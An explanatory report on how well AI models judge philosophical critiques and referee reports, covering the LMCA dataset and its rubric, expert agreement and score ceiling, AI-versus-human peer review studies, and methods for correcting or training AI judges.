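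Cooper and colleagues designed LMCA for what they call conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer but that people can still make progress on by arguing. Many of the positions concern ethics, decision theory or the philosophy of mind. Others concern politics or AI safety, so parts of the dataset fall outside academic philosophy.

### Where the positions and critiques come from

Graders judge each critique against a specific text. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory fails when infinite amounts of happiness are at stake. His objection is sensible if Alice said nothing about infinite cases, but almost irrelevant if she limited her theory to finite ones. Two people can agree about this while disagreeing about utilitarianism, which is why Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to rate in context.

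The dataset has grown, so figures from different dates describe different sets of texts. The paper, dated September 2025, covers 951 critiques of 442 positions, and the August 2026 release has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. The detailed agreement figures come from the paper, while the estimated ceiling of 85 comes from the newer release. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used only part of the dataset, scoring some AI models on 747 critiques and others on 324, all by human authors, so its results aren't comparable with results from either full version.

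In the paper's version, 168 positions come from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, 68 mainly from AI models and 41 from students' philosophy coursework. The team wrote most of the others or took them from existing datasets.

AI models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The researchers had models write many critiques and had their best AI judges rate them all. They kept critiques on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, rightly or wrongly, then chose among these by hand. This selection makes the test harder for AI judges, but it also means the critiques are not representative of what the models usually write.

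### The seven ratings

| Dimension | What a rating of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false. |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks. |
| Correctness | Everything the critique says is true. |
| Clarity | A reader who makes some effort can tell what the critique argues. |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique helps to assess the position. |
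| Single issue | The critique makes one point rather than several independent ones. |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality. |

Centrality and strength have roughly numerical meanings. Suppose that, on some position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X alone would reduce that to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about a third. Strength is the share of confidence in the attacked claims that someone who had accepted them should lose because of the objection.

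For the overall rating, graders multiply centrality by strength, then adjust the result for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation surrounded by confused and mistaken prose might get only 0.5.

Several rules should reduce conclusion bias. Graders imagine a reader who finds the position compelling and hasn't yet thought of any objections. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both estimate how far that reader's confidence should fall. Bare disagreement gets a low rating, and an appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so a critique that says only "most philosophers reject dualism" has a strength of 0.

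Graders also read positions fairly literally. If a position is only that one voting system resists tactical voting better than another, the objection that the first system elects more extremists has a centrality of 0, because the position isn't about which system is better overall.

The rubric has no separate rating for originality, and graders are not supposed to lower a critique's strength rating because they already knew the point. This makes ratings depend less on what a grader has read. But an AI judge could therefore do well on LMCA without being able to tell a new argument from a textbook one, which a journal referee has to do.

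### A critique near 0 and a critique near 1

One position in LMCA is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers, following David Hume, think is impossible. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

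The position is that both premises are factual, since the first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second is that her beliefs are true. According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought." According to another, premise 2 contains one, because the argument needs it to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen gave these ratings, in that order.

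| Dimension | "Ought" is in premise 1 | "Ought" is in premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because reporting a moral belief isn't the same as making a moral claim. Someone who says that a child believes in Santa Claus hasn't said that Santa exists. The critique still gets full marks for centrality, because the position would fail if premise 1 did make a moral claim.

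Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9. It wrote that premise 1 describes a belief, but that the content of the belief "smuggles in" a moral claim. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

Another position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, has several advantages. One is that voters can express their preferences honestly without voting strategically. In one critique's example, Alice likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C. Voting for both A and B would show her preferences best. But if she is sure that C will lose, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically.

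| Grader | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

All four thought the critique substantially weakened the claim about strategy but did not address approval voting's other advantages. Their ratings differed by up to 0.39 on strength, 0.13 on the product and only 0.08 overall.

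The product varies less because graders can describe the same judgment in two ways. Suppose a critique says that approval voting violates a very important criterion, and a grader agrees about the violation but thinks the criterion is unimportant. If the grader takes the target to be the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, the critique is central but weak. If the grader takes it to be the claim that approval voting meets this criterion, the critique is strong but not central. Either way, the critique does little harm to the position, and the product is low.

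Multiplying centrality by strength also means that adding a failed argument to a good one doesn't lower the product. If a critique refutes half the support for a position, its centrality is 0.5, its strength is 1 and the product is 0.5. If the author adds an unsuccessful attack on the other half, centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.5, so the product stays the same. The bad argument lowers the correctness rating instead.

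Cooper and colleagues therefore don't compare graders, or score AI judges, on centrality or strength alone.

### How the experts rated the critiques

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper's version of the dataset. Oesterheld rated 211, Kastner 130 and Nguyen 103, while Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, who helped check the ratings, rated 43 and 25. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, which announced an early version, says that some critiques took more than half an hour. At ten minutes each, Cooper's ratings would have taken about 158 hours, which probably explains why the others rated fewer.

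The newer release depends on Cooper just as heavily. According to Cooper and colleagues, she rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. The release has 2,140 ratings, so at most 679 critiques can have more than one, and more than half must have only one.

Except in some early ratings, graders couldn't see where a critique came from. They gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. When two graders differed widely, they discussed the critique. A grader who had overlooked something, such as another way to read the position, could add a new rating and explain the change, but the dataset keeps the original rating.

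Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges. This can catch real mistakes, but only those the AI judges didn't share. Any rating she changes will also tend to move toward theirs, so comparing the AI judges with her revised ratings will make them look slightly better than they are. Cooper and colleagues avoid this in several comparisons by using her first ratings.

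### Agreement before and after discussion

The paper measures agreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, where 0 is perfect agreement. The overall rating counts for half. Centrality × strength counts for 20%, clarity and correctness for 10% each, and dead weight and single issue for 5% each. If the human grader rated a critique's clarity below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, because the other ratings mean little when the critique is too unclear to understand.

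For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the first Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 overall, with a product of 0.9 and a correctness rating of 1, while Cooper's values were all 0. The difference is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Nguyen's ratings of the same critique differ from Cooper's by only 0.045.

The next table shows how far the other main graders differed from Cooper's first ratings, and how far GPT-5, the best AI judge in September 2025, differed from her on the same critiques.

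| Second grader | Critiques | Second grader's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The team also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, while Gloor rated 43 and Finnveden rated 23. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were instructed to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, not simply because others disagreed.

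| Ratings of the 52 critiques | Difference from the group's final average |
|---|---|
| Six graders, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Six graders, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper, after rechecking but before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The comparison with GPT-5 slightly favors the humans because the final average includes each grader's own final rating. With four graders, each rating is only three-quarters as far from the average of all four as it is from the average of the other three.

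Graders may defer to each other in a discussion, so Cooper's results are more informative than the group's. She rechecked most of her ratings before she saw her colleagues', so she couldn't have been deferring to them. This recheck alone reduced her difference from the final average by more than a third. She had the AI judges' ratings available, but thought that rereading helped her much more. Much of her initial disagreement with the group therefore probably came from oversights, which rereading or extra graders can correct. The evidence isn't conclusive, because her ratings count toward the final average and she may have persuaded the others to adopt them.

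### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the large disagreements arose because graders interpreted the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Vague critiques were especially hard to grade consistently. Some AI-written ones made a correct point but then continued in a way that suggested the model hadn't understood it, and graders differed over how much credit to give.

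Graders' use of background knowledge was another problem. One position is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. One critique of it is that the selection harms nobody, because the child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this plausible, but philosophers have raised well-known objections to the principle behind it. A grader who considers those objections will rate the critique lower than one who considers only the text.

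The discussions reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. Three stayed above that, including one about whether a thought experiment was convincing. The position in that case was that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only other people's active interference can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same constraint all their lives, so it seems strange to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

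The graders also disagreed about a critique of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its four overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The graders differed on how far the critique was already "priced in," meaning that anyone who wrote the proposal would have known about the objection and accepted the drawback.

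More graders would only show how many experts find the comparison about legs convincing. Cooper and colleagues say that such differences in intuition caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation. They also say that graders with opposite views about one critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports their claim that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, but they acknowledge that other graders might have produced different results.

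### How the ceiling of 85 arises

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the newer LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. It doesn't use the weighted differences. The estimated ceiling of 85 is therefore a correlation of 0.85, and it is based on the roughly 50 critiques that four to six people rated.

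If this ceiling of 0.85 is the square root of the ratings' reliability, the reliability is 0.85², or about 0.72. But neither Epoch AI's summary nor the August announcement shows such a calculation. For the older measure, Cooper and colleagues estimated a ceiling more directly. They treated the group's final average as the truth and calculated how much a judge who matched it would differ from Cooper. The difference was 0.126 for her first ratings and 0.079 for those she had rechecked. Applying the same method to correlations could give 0.85 without the square-root formula.

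The two methods should give similar results if the final average is close to what an unlimited number of independent experts would say. If the discussion spread one person's mistake to the whole group, the direct method would treat the mistake as the truth.

Whichever method the researchers used, about 50 critiques are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely. A correlation of 0.85 across 50 independent items has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 0.91. Using several graders should narrow the interval a little, but critiques of the same position aren't fully independent, which widens it. An AI judge that scored 80 might be 11 points below the true ceiling or above it.

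The ceiling also depends on how many people rated each critique. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.72, the average of four experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.91. The ceiling is then about 95 for critiques with four raters and 85 for those that only Cooper rated.

A reliability of 0.72 is about twice the average for journal reviewers. The detailed rubric and short texts probably help, as does the wide range of quality, since the dataset includes many worthless critiques that experts can easily tell from excellent ones. If the overall ratings have a standard deviation of 0.33, a reliability of 0.72 implies a typical error of about 0.17. In a set of competent critiques whose quality had a standard deviation of only 0.15, errors of the same size would reduce the reliability to 0.42 and the ceiling to 65. The true figure might be even lower, because Cooper and colleagues found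 ratings of strength between about 0.2 and 0.8 harder to determine precisely than those near 0 or 1. Someone planning to compare good AI-written objections with philosophers' objections shouldn't count on a reliability of 0.72.

### How well AI models judge the critiques

In September 2025, the paper ranked models by how often they put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties when the human ratings were further apart. GPT-5 had the lowest average penalty, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.090, while several small models did no better than chance. Letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error.

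By squared error, only a few of the leading models did better than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3. Comparing ratings by order or correlation avoids this odd result, but correlation can miss inflated ratings. A judge that turned every 0 into 0.5 and every 0.5 into 0.75 would correlate perfectly with the experts, even though it rated worthless critiques as serious problems.

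Models had improved by August 2026, but Cooper and colleagues report that the best still scored well below 85 on LMCA. They loosely estimate that scores will start to approach the ceiling about a year later.

The most widely quoted figure from that release is for the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines LMCA (60% of the total) with two other tests. ACCoRD (20%) checks whether a model's answers are consistent, such as whether it ever says that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. DTBench (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. These questions have correct answers, and Epoch AI notes that the dataset groups questions about a model's own attitudes separately, such as whether it would take one box in Newcomb's problem.

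Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6 (plus or minus 2.1). The estimated ceiling for the index is 91, which is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100. Neither number is comparable to the LMCA ceiling of 85, because LMCA makes up only 60% of the index. A model could score 73.6 on the index with 56 on LMCA and perfect scores on the other two tests, or with 70 on LMCA and an average of 79 on the other two.

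These scores all measure how well AI models judge critiques. To test how well models write them, researchers can have one model write a new critique and another rate it, with the experts' ratings of existing critiques as examples. Cooper and colleagues say this gives fairly accurate ratings.

The experts' ratings of the 478 AI-written critiques cannot replace such a test. Cooper and colleagues found that these critiques were disproportionately weak, but many were in the dataset because they had divided or fooled AI judges. The human-written critiques include long ones that the team wrote, and the team rated almost all of those as strong. Comparing the two groups would therefore show little about how well AI models and philosophers usually write objections.

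### One main grader and a small group

Because most critiques have only Cooper's rating, an AI judge's score mainly measures how closely it agrees with her. If she consistently undervalues thought experiments, a judge that also undervalues them will score higher than one that assesses them correctly. A model trained on her ratings could learn such biases and score above 85 without being a better judge of philosophy.

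The second ratings show that her judgments are not unusual within the group. But four of the six graders co-wrote the paper, and they had worked together on the rubric and discussed many of the critiques, so they may well share views about what makes an argument good. One of the positions also comes from Oesterheld's own blog post.

Their ratings of the second Aunt Dahlia critique are a possible example. All three gave it 1.00 for strength, the rating for a critique that completely refutes its target. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 alone doesn't imply that anyone should do anything, since it could be true even if Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather. Someone who took that reply seriously would rate the critique below 1.

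The best check would be to have philosophers from outside the group rate the 50 or so shared critiques. At 5 to 15 minutes per critique, this would take each philosopher about 4 to 13 hours. If they agreed with the original graders about as well as those graders had agreed with each other before discussion, LMCA's ratings would be much better evidence of expert opinion. If they agreed well among themselves but not with the original graders, the ceiling of 85 would apply only to agreement with one group.

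### What AI-written critiques do to the scores

The graders could often recognize AI prose, so any bias against it would lower their ratings of AI-written critiques. An AI judge with the same bias would then get credit for matching those ratings.

A judge could also use authorship as a shortcut. Suppose that the AI-written half of the critiques has an average rating of 0.15, the human-written half averages 0.45, and all the ratings together have a standard deviation of 0.33. A judge that identified only the type of author and gave each critique its group's average would have a correlation of 0.15 / 0.33 = 0.45 with the experts, for a score of 45, without assessing any arguments. Cooper and colleagues suspect that such shortcuts could produce strong results. Reporting separate correlations for human-written and AI-written critiques would prevent this shortcut from working.

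Some models seem to make the opposite mistake. In a test from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a Qwen model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the AI-written critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally bad human-written ones. The fluency of AI prose may raise the model's scores. The difference could also come from how the team chose the critiques, since some of the bad AI-written ones are in LMCA because other AI judges had overrated them.

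## Grading referee reports and using AI systems as graders

Grading a referee report takes longer than grading an essay of the same length, because the grader also has to read the manuscript. Researchers who want to grade hundreds of reports or essays have good reason to try an AI judge.

### What a good referee report does

An author needs to learn from a report what is wrong with the manuscript and what might fix it, while an editor needs to learn whether the main argument holds. A report misleads both if it lists faults the manuscript doesn't have or buries a fatal fault under trivial ones.

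Suppose several philosophers have agreed that a manuscript has five real faults, one of them fatal. Two referees then report on it.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms | 12 | 3 |
| Correct criticisms | 9 | 3 |
| Agreed faults found | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fatal fault | Missed | Listed first |

Report A identifies more of the agreed faults, but its other six correct criticisms concern typing errors and missing references, and the author would have to answer three mistaken criticisms. Report B is more useful to the editor because it identifies the fault that decides whether the paper is accepted. A study should therefore record how many of a report's criticisms are correct, how many of the agreed faults it identifies, and whether it lists the worst fault first.

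An editor who read only the two reports could easily prefer A, which is longer and looks more thorough. Three of A's criticisms are mistaken, but nothing in the report shows which ones. Asking editors which report they prefer measures how persuasive the reports are, and a confident false criticism can be very persuasive.

### Human and AI reviews of 124 papers

King and Worthington (2026) make the boldest claim for AI referee reports in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before submission to a journal. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers, ten of which had two reviews. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high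 quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one review of each paper from the human reviewers' instructions and another from a prompt designed for AI, with web access. GPT-5.5, which is made by a different company, OpenAI, then compared the human and AI reviews. Three former journal editors also compared ten randomly chosen pairs, according to Times Higher Education. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review 100% of the time, and the editors preferred it 87% of the time. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

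Turner (2026) explains in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know that one review in each pair came from an AI model. Unless they guessed, prejudice for or against AI couldn't have affected their choices.

In describing the papers, King and Worthington mention statistical analyses, formal mathematical models and purely qualitative studies, but not philosophy. In philosophy, Takeshita and Matsuda's AI commentaries are close to referee reports, but the two had not yet run their planned blind test when they published. We therefore do not yet know how well AI systems referee philosophy papers, and the evidence below comes from other fields.

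### How much ten pairs can support

The editors' 87% is 26 of 30 judgments, since three editors each judged all ten pairs. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 69% to 96%. But an especially poor human review would lose with all three editors, so the judgments contain less information than 30 independent ones.

A more cautious calculation counts each pair once, by which review most editors preferred. The human reviews received four of the 30 votes and needed two to win a pair, so they won at most two pairs, and the AI reviews won at least eight.

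| Pairs won by the AI review | 95% interval for its true win rate | Chance of a result at least this lopsided if neither kind is better |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 11% |
| 9 of 10 | 55% to nearly 100% | 2% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 0.2% |

The result is at best strong evidence that these three editors would usually prefer the AI review, and at worst not statistically significant. Other editors might have different tastes. The sample is also far too small to show whether the AI reviews do better on some kinds of paper than on others.

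The AI judge's result is much more precise, with 134 wins out of 134 and a 95% interval from about 97% to 100%. But this interval only covers how often GPT-5.5 would prefer such reviews, and it would be just as narrow if GPT-5.5 were responding to their style.

The editors' 87% preference for the AI reviews is also surprisingly high for such a subjective task, because noise in judgments pulls win rates toward 50%. If the editors' judgments were about as reliable as a typical journal reviewer's (0.34), the AI reviews would have to be about 2.7 standard deviations better to win 87% of the time, a very large gap between two sets of competent reviews. Perhaps the editors agreed much more closely than journal reviewers do because nearly every AI review had some obvious advantage, such as covering every part of the paper. The win rate alone doesn't show whether that advantage would help an author.

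### Whether the editors were judging form or substance

Musgrave, a political scientist, objects that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the papers, so they could judge form but not scholarship, and that the researchers offered no placebo test to separate the two. He also objects to scoring reviews on how well they follow a rubric, because he thinks the best human referees find the few problems that matter most and help the editor reach a judgment, rather than list every small fault. He ran King and Worthington's paper through Claude Opus 5.5, which also concluded that they had overstated their results.

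King and Worthington don't seem to have replied to him publicly, but their paper partly addresses the point about form. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. The advantage also held among reviews of similar length. These checks come close to the placebo test that Musgrave says is missing, and they make polish an unlikely explanation for the whole result.

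His point about the missing papers is harder to answer. King and Worthington confirm that the overall ranking used the reviews alone. The lower error rate comes from a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, but a review can be free of errors and still miss the fault that should decide the verdict on the paper. Together, the two tests give good evidence that the AI reviews were accurate as well as appealing, but they don't show that the reviews ranked the faults correctly.

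Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from other readers: nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model generated the dimensions on which the judges compared the reviews, and the editors may have been judging work outside their own fields. Erz thinks language models review papers very well and praises the researchers' care. The narrow range of papers is probably the most important limit for philosophy, because reviewers can look for a missing robustness check in any statistical paper, but a philosophical argument often fails in a way particular to that argument.

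Turner distinguishes improving a paper from deciding whether to publish it. The study covers only the first, since rapidPeer told its reviewers not to focus on whether a draft suited a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the authors' revisions improved the papers.

### Checking criticisms one at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used a slower method that addresses Musgrave's main objection. They recruited 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and gave each scientist papers in their own subfield. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. The scientists decided whether each one was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it, stopping if it failed a test. The work took 469 hours,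 or about ten minutes per criticism.

| | Best human reviewer | Worst human reviewer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| Significance, from 0 to 2 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Enough evidence | 92.2% | 89.7% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| Correct, highly significant and well supported | 48.2% | 36.2% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 50.2% |

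The AI systems made more mistaken criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct criticisms were more often important. A single overall preference would have hidden this tradeoff. When the scientists judged whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review as matching or exceeding the best human review only 48.6% of the time. That is far below the 87% in King and Worthington's study, though that study used a newer AI model and different human reviewers.

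The percentages in the last row of the table probably overstate how well the AI systems did. Kim and colleagues told each system to make at most five criticisms, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine. A reviewer who can list only five faults will leave out typing errors, which raises the share of criticisms that are significant, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for AI. The scientists' ratings include 544 fully successful criticisms by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2. A fair comparison would give the human reviewers and the AI systems the same limit.

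The scientists didn't agree very well about which criticisms were correct. Two scientists gave the same verdict on 85.8% of 908 criticisms, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's coefficient, which is 0.82, but it can be high just because most verdicts are "correct." The scientists agreed on how significant a criticism was only 59.9% of the time, even though they were specialists in the field. Philosophers would probably find it at least as hard to agree on which criticisms matter.

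Researchers can also measure a reviewer's accuracy by planting errors in papers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint that repeated a 2008 experiment with medical papers. The 607 human reviewers in 2008 found 27% of the planted errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. The comparison is unfair to the humans, because nobody had asked them to list every error, and many may have stopped after finding one that justified rejection.

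The difference between reviewers' popularity and their accuracy also appears in a much larger trial. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, an AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured perceived accuracy. The organizers separately tested whether the system could catch errors planted in papers, and it did significantly better than the underlying language model on its own.

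Philosophers could plant faults too, for example by changing the meaning of a key term partway through a sound paper, or by deleting the premise that answers an obvious counterexample. They would have to choose faults that both sides of the debate recognize as faults.

### An AI judge of counterexamples

All these methods take many hours of experts' time, and an AI judge costs far less. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether one can replace philosophers, because people scored some of the same texts as its AI judge.

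The experiment is based on a game that philosophy students play, in which one player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. AI models then produced counterexamples and repairs in turn. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both and also judged whether each counterexample was valid.

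Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of these counterexamples. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. We can work out how the 300 human verdicts compared with Opus's from these figures and the number of disagreements.

| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |

Humans also rejected 90% of the counterexamples that Opus rejected, but they accepted only 47% of the ones it accepted. Researchers could therefore use a judge like this to discard bad counterexamples, but not to certify good ones.

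One definition required games to have rules, and the proposed counterexample was children's make-believe. Four of the five humans said that make-believe without rules isn't a game. Opus accepted the counterexample, saying that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat make-believe as a game. All five humans and Opus agreed on other cases. For example, they all accepted a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun."

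The humans also often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.10 to 0.38 and an average of 0.27. Opus's kappas with the individual humans averaged 0.33, so it seems to agree with them slightly better than they agree among themselves. But by percentage agreement, two humans agreed more often (68%) than Opus and a human did (64%). The measures differ because kappa corrects for chance agreement, and Opus accepts so many counterexamples that it would match the humans less often by chance. Its leniency still matters, because a study that used Opus alone would report nearly twice as many valid counterexamples.

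Consistent leniency matters less when researchers only want to compare two groups, because it raises the scores of both. Opus judged 36% of its own counterexamples valid, compared with 21% of those from a mixture of other models. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that Opus is more capable, which is plausible. But Opus may also grade its own work more leniently. The humans judged only counterexamples that Opus had written, and they would have to judge some from the other models too to rule out this bias.

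### Correcting an AI judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often an AI judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its totals. Kim and colleagues did this when GPT-5.4 decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. They measured its error rates on 164 pairs that people had labeled, then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from the study of medical tests:

true share = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

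In the counterexample game, Opus accepted 96 of the 204 counterexamples that a human rejected, a false acceptance rate of 47%. It accepted 84 of the 96 that a human accepted, or 88%. For the 60 shared counterexamples, the formula necessarily converts Opus's 60% acceptance rate into the humans' 32%.

Applied to all of Opus's counterexamples, the formula gives (0.36 − 0.47) / (0.88 − 0.47), or about −27%, which is impossible. The 60 came from early in the game, when the definitions were simple and valid counterexamples were easier to find. Opus accepted 69% of the first counterexamples to each definition, but only 17% to 30% from the sixth onward. Its error rates on the early ones evidently don't apply to the later ones. Researchers who want to correct an AI judge have to sample from all the texts it will score, including the most difficult.

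Scores on a scale from 1 to 10 allow a similar correction. Suppose researchers have AI and human essays on 1,000 prompts, but philosophers can grade the essays on only 40. The AI judge scores all the essays and puts the AI ones 0.9 points ahead on average. On the 40 shared prompts, it puts them 0.8 points ahead, while the philosophers put them 0.5 points behind. The judge therefore overrates the AI essays by 1.3 points, and the corrected result puts them 0.4 points behind (0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4).

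This uses the extra 960 prompts without trusting the judge, provided that the 40 are a random sample, but the gain in precision may be small. If the judge's differences between essays have a correlation of 0.5 with the philosophers', even an unlimited number of extra prompts reduces the variance of the estimate by only a quarter (0.5²), which is equivalent to having philosophers grade 53 prompts instead of 40. With four graders and a reliability of 0.63, a flawless judge's correlation would be 0.79, and the 40 prompts would be equivalent to 108. The gain is limited because the researchers still need the philosophers' noisy scores to measure the judge's error.

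### A judge trained on experts' ratings

Researchers can also train a judge to agree with experts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small language model, using LMCA's expert-rated critiques. The model reads a position and a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training moved the probabilities toward the expert's rating but left some on nearby digits, because the experts are uncertain too.

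The researchers tested the model on critiques that weren't in its training data, with the data divided five different ways. Training improved the model every time and closed about half of its gap with Claude Opus 4.8. Longer training, on one of these divisions, helped much more. The average penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the standard training, and to 0.053 after four times as many passes through the data.

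Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. Before training, the Qwen model gave 0.9 or more to 17 of 58 bad AI-written critiques (29%) and 4 of 42 bad human-written ones (10%). These counts are small and come from one split of the data, so the gap of about 20 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points either way. After training, the model rated no critique in either group that high.

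Fluent prose may explain the gap, but so may the selection of AI-written critiques, since LMCA's builders kept some that other AI judges had overrated. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this selection as fairly weak and says that nobody chose critiques to fool this model. Even so, the difference between 29% and 10% is not a good estimate of how much more often AI-written nonsense fools a judge in general. Estimating that would require a random sample of critiques from each source.

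The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so it hadn't just memorized phrases. The untrained model's ratings hardly changed after rewriting, so exact wording probably didn't cause its mistakes. A confident tone or tidy structure could survive rewriting and still cause them. The trained model might have learned that AI-written critiques are usually bad, since most of the bad ones it saw were AI-written. Testing it on excellent AI-written critiques would show whether it now rates those too low.

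### Why a judge inherits its graders' limits

Researchers choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with experts, and this can lead them to choose the wrong one. In the earlier example, philosophical merit accounts for 0.2 of the variance in a grader's scores and a shared liking for fluent prose accounts for 0.1. Suppose one AI judge measures merit perfectly and ignores fluency, while another rewards both in the same proportions as the graders. The second judge will agree with the graders more closely, even though the first is better at measuring merit.

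| | Correlation with one grader | Correlation with merit |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that measures merit alone | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Judge that also rewards fluency | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The second judge agrees better with the graders because it makes the same mistake they do. Adding graders raises both correlations in the first column, but the second judge stays ahead. A study that selects or trains a judge by its agreement with experts will therefore pass on the experts' shared errors, and it will seem more successful the more of those errors the judge reproduces.

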